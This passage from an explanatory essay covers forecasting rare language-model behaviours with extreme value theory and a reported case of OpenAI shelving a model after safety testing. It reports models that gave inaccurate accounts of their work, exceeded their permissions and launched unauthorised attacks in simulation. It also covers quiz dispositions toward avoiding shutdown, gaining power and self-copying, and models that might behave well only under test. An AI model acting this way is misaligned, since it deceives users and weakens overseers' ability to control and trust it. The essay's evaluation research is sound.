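A company may test a model on a thousand questions and then let the public ask it a billion. Behaviour too rare to appear in the test could happen every day after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such behaviour with *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of the largest or smallest results in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a river's worst flood in 1,000 years from only 50 years of records.

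Extreme value theory has a result for maximums that resembles the central limit theorem for sums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers relied on one of these, the Gumbel pattern.

They started from the fact that a model can respond differently each time it receives the same question. If *p* is the probability that a question produces some unwanted behaviour, they convert it to a score,

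ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the highest score to expect among *n* questions lies on a straight line when plotted against ln *n*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to a larger *n*. An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow.

| Number of questions | Highest *p* to expect | Known from |
|---|---|---|
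| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

Here the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in questions, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. The method works because it measures how close the model came to misbehaving. In most of the experiments, the researchers measured this by reading the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful text, so they didn't have to wait for the model to write it.

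They first applied the method to requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested several versions of Claude on 100 to 1,000 questions and used the results to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. But the average error across all the forecasts was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for their method.

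They also tried to forecast dispositions. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different opening instructions, of the kind a company might write for a medical or sales assistant, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. In the harder cases, where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, the errors were 14 and 18 points, a fairly small improvement. What a model chooses in a quiz may also differ from what it does when it has the chance to act.

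The method assumes that questions after release will resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, but drew all the questions from the same source. People who want dangerous information will change their questions when the first ones fail, and customers will find uses that the developer never considered. The developer also has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, and someone who tested a model for insecure code would have had no reason to measure how often it recommends enslaving humanity.

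### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users.

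The model was also less prone than earlier ones to what OpenAI calls laziness, or giving up when a task gets difficult. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI faced a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. These goals could conflict, because a model that is reluctant to give up may also be reluctant to stop and ask. Someone who knew that OpenAI was training for persistence could have predicted that the model would overstep its authority more often. Predicting how much more often would have been far harder, and the press reports give no rates.

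OpenAI presumably expected the model to pass its tests when it planned an October release. If so, the people who knew most about the recipe were wrong, and they found out by testing the finished model. The tests acted as a filter of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI intends to keep the base model and train it further, which will be a harder test of that filter. The model should pass if the new training makes it more honest in general, but it would also pass if it had learned to be honest only in situations that resemble the tests. The score alone wouldn't show which had happened, just as BERT's standard test didn't show which models understood "the doctor visited the lawyer".

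### From present models to more capable ones

People who expect these results to carry over can point out that several trends favour forecasting. Luck made less difference in larger models in three of the studies above, and larger models' preferences were more consistent and more like those of other models. Emergent misalignment has appeared in models from different companies and after training on several subjects. If these patterns continue, a developer could learn a lot about an expensive model by training cheaper ones first. The developer would then be in a much better position than Klurl and Trapaucius, who had no earlier fleshlings to study.

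There are also good reasons for doubt. The largest model in PolyPythias has less than an eightieth as many adjustable numbers as the model trained to reason in Greek, and that larger model's scores still varied considerably between seeds. Agreement between runs on ordinary text may not extend to unusual situations, where McCoy's models differed from one another. Today's most advanced systems also go through long trial-and-error training on complex tasks, unlike the small models in most of these studies.

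Greater ability can also change what a test measures, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. Some dispositions may not appear until a system can act on them, so a smooth trend in smaller models could end without warning, as one did in Lenski's flasks after 31,500 generations.

The two sides disagree most about large jumps in ability. There is little direct evidence about those, but there is some about small steps. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor on honesty. These models came from one company within a short time, and a forecaster who assumed that each would behave at least as well as the last would have been wrong both times.
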